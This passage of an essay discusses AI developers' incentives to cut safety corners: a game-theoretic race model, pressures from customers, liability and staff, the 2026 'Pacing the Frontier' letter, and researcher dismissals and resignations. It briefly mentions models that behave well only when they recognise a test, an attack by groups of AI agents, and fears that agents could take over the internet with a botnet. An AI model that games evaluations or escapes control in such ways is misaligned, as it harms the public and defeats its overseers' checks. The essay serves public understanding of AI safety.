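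A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. A high µ means that the race depends mostly on skill, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team. But the team also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

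s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2 and face an 80% risk. Each of the five is less likely to win than a team with only one rival, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the formulas produce these risks of disaster:

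| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information increases the risk because a team that learns it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) has a safety level of only 0.3.

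Adding competitors can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### Do AI developers behave like this?

The model assumes that one team wins everything. So far, several developers have sold similar AI systems at the same time, and those a few months behind have stayed in business. The assumption would become more realistic if AI improved itself so quickly that a small lead became decisive.

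It also assumes that safety always slows development. Anthropic did lose time when it froze its training environments for a month, but it also repaired broken tasks during the freeze, which should make later training more productive. A developer has less reason to skip precautions that improve its product.

Two other assumptions may make the model too optimistic. The first is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, however, models from more than one developer reached real systems, and a developer in third place could also cause harm. The second is that the teams treat a disaster as a total loss for themselves. A company that expected the public to bear most of the damage would choose less safety than the model predicts.

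The finding about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and the model does not represent teams checking each other's safety, so the finding is not necessarily an argument against letting outsiders inspect developers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to leave the equilibrium, but acknowledge that secrecy can make the necessary trust harder to build. An assessor could provide that trust, while giving rivals little new reason to race, by confirming that a company's safeguards work without revealing how good its next model is.

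Developers also sometimes slow down on their own, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining in November. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what increases the pressure to cut corners than for predicting what a particular company will do.

### Pressures in the other direction

Customers can make safety profitable. A business may pay more for an agent that won't leak its data, for example. This incentive is stronger for faults that customers notice than for hidden ones, such as a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that developers invest far too little in alignment even for their own selfish interests, because safer models would sell better. If so, some neglected work already meets the condition φB > c, and developers could correct this business mistake without help from regulators or rivals.

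Liability raises φ directly. If the developer in the first example expected courts to charge it for another fifth of the harm that the work would prevent, its share would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the hour would return 1.5. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei says he wants developers to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. But he does not think liability is enough. Liability is limited because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and because somebody has to trace the harm to a model.

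Developers can gain a good reputation by looking careful, which may take less work than being careful. Concern about reputation can also discourage openness, since a company that publishes its failures gives critics more material than one that keeps quiet.

Recruitment may be a stronger pressure, because there are few experienced researchers and they can judge a company's practices better than most customers can. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He calls this a "race to the top". He doesn't name the practices or give figures, and the claim supports his argument for founding Anthropic. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to show they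 would fit in.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

Many employees care about safety whether or not it is profitable. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys" and leave. That gives employees some influence over a company that could otherwise ignore public criticism.

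### Why ask to slow down together?

An agreement can make safety work worthwhile for developers that would not do it alone. Suppose that three developers each receive a tenth of the benefit of any safety work, and each agrees to fund one of the hours in the first example. Each pays 1 and receives 0.5 from each of the three hours, for a net gain of 0.5. But a developer that secretly broke the agreement would pay nothing and still receive 1 from the others' work. If all three cheated, none would gain anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios makes the same comparison in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

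On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon had 1,224.

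The signatories included Amodei and two of the people responsible for safety staff at OpenAI, Mark Chen and Saachi Jain. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic employees signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The estimate uses LinkedIn headcounts, which are much higher than other published figures. If Anthropic had about 3,000 employees, OpenAI 4,500 and Google DeepMind 4,000, the shares would be roughly 18%, 8% and 5%.

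Signing the letter was probably not very risky at Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern was widespread, including among senior staff, but weaker evidence that employees would oppose their own managers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

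Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

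Some legislators wanted developers to begin coordinated pacing immediately. The leading lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote in a September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

The most common objection is that slowing AI development would help a rival country. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with some reason. Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to be accompanied by restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so that China cannot overtake the United States. Such restrictions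 might make American companies more willing to slow down, but they also give China less reason to cooperate.

Competition law is another obstacle, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, warned. Rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, and customers would struggle to tell a safety agreement from one meant to protect profits. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

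Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but doubted that research itself would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers but would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal test.

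Some critics question Amodei's motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a possible share sale. Warning about a product's power can also advertise it, and a limit on progress could protect the leading companies. These motives are a reason for outsiders to check how the limits would work, but they don't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

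Wiblin objects more specifically that the federal bill Anthropic had privately circulated would let an order to stop a model expire after 45 days and appeared designed to take away states' power to issue such orders. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and in November he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

Others think the proposals are too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the July letter was "softpedaling". He doubts that security measures and oversight could contain a rapidly self-improving AI. Amodei still rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states could get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause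 that included every country. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much about whether anyone can make very powerful AI safe.

### What individual employees stand to gain or lose

An employee who delays a launch by reporting a fault faces a similar problem to a developer that funds public research. The public gets most of the benefit, while the employee may annoy a manager and lose money. Someone with $2 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if the delay reduced the share price by 5%.

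Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worried that a high salary and equity could affect his judgement. He planned to keep his finances secure enough that he could leave, or see Anthropic's shares lose value, without difficulty.

Promotion decisions can favour work with visible results. A researcher who improves a model's test score can point to the higher score, while one who prevents an incident has to persuade managers that it would otherwise have happened. A developer could reduce this disadvantage by rewarding staff for well-supported warnings, including those that delay a product.

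Publication helps researchers show their work to future employers, but safety findings may reveal a weakness or a trade secret. Carlsmith negotiated his publication terms before joining Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A junior researcher may not be able to get such terms.

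Moving between employers gives safety staff bargaining power and spreads knowledge. Jan Leike went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and Dylan Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Moves between evaluators and developers can create a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to assess it leniently. "Cool off" periods, like those in OpenAI's agreements with its assessors, can reduce this conflict. But if these periods keep evaluators out of the best-paid jobs for too long, fewer people may want to become evaluators.

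### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended dismissing Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni the week before. All three had worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that they had broken policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

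Each of the researchers described a different explanation from the company.

- Wang said OpenAI told her that she had been fired for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she wrote, and had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.
- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation. He said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
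- Balesni was working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

Balesni believed the real reason for the dismissals was that the three had put safety before OpenAI's short-term interests, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In an open letter, the three denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press and said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wiblin found it suspicious that OpenAI gave three different reasons in three simultaneous meetings. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals began with a leak investigation. That report fits OpenAI's statement that it was concerned about sensitive information, but does not show that any of the three leaked anything.

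Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence OpenAI has kept private, but the dismissals could discourage other staff either way. If talking to METR was part of Korbak's job and he was dismissed for how he did it, colleagues need to know where the limit is. OpenAI could explain the rule without publishing details of anyone's case.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI and METR signed a limited agreement in November.

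### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, not on a safety team. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He called for more coordination and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

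Anthropic employees can keep their shares only once they vest, after six months, so Coxon left with none. He still held equity in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up shares makes it more likely that he was sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

Coxon's account supports the race model's description of the pressure on developers, although he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His concern was about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

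Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger and Coxon apparently shared much of the same worry, but Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed.

### Should safety-minded people work inside developers?

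The best argument for working inside an AI company is that some safety work is very difficult to do elsewhere. Carlsmith mentions studying alignment in the most advanced models, giving the public evidence of dangerous behaviour, and setting an example for other companies. Someone also has to decide how Claude should behave, and he thinks a person worried about catastrophe could do that well.

Carlsmith makes this argument even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He argues that a particular employee's work could make things better even at a harmful company.

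Critics reply that a talented employee also helps the company race. Safety work can make a model easier to sell, and a respected researcher can lead the public to trust the company too much. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought he should campaign for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people working on AI safety, which could make them think alike or hesitate to criticise the company.

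People outside AI developers can speak more freely and push for limits that would cost the developers money. Wiblin calls for more journalists, experts and campaigners to hold the companies to account, and thinks this work has achieved a lot for its size. It may also require less access to the companies than evaluation does, since campaigners can use what a company has already published. Wiblin also wants employees to object from inside, because they often learn about problems first.

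Under the public-good model, how much a person adds by taking a safety job depends on what would happen if they turned it down. A developer has good reason to fill a post that protects its secrets or keeps customers happy, so another candidate would probably do much of the same work. It has less reason to pay for research that its rivals could use for free. Someone who wants to increase the total amount of safety work would therefore do better to look for a job doing such research, either at a non-profit or on a developer's team that is free to publish.

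Working inside an AI developer is harder to justify if the employee cannot influence decisions or afford to resign. Carlsmith said he would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as much as he wanted. Setting such conditions before joining makes it easier for employees to notice later if they or the job have changed.
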